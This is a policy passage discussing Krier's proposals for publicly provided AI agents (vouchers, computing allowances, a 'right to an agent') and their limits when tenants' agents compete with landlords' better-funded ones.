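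Providing agents publicly is the most direct way to address exclusion. Krier suggests vouchers like those for Swedish schools, a basic allowance of computing power for everyone, or a "right to an agent" in areas such as legal disputes and dealings with the government. Neither Google's protocol nor the AI Act contains such a right. A public agent would let a poor tenant steer her own side of a negotiation, but by itself it would not help her judge the result or change the terms everyone gets.

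Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero as the technology gets cheaper, which holds for an agent of fixed quality. But if a tenant's result depends on how her agent compares with the landlord's, the city would have to raise the allowance whenever landlords bought better agents, or cap what landlords could use. Landlords would have a strong incentive to get around a cap by renting computing power elsewhere. A government that supplied everyone's agent might also be tempted to influence what it recommends. Vouchers that people could spend with competing providers would make that harder, but tenants would then need a way to tell which providers were good.
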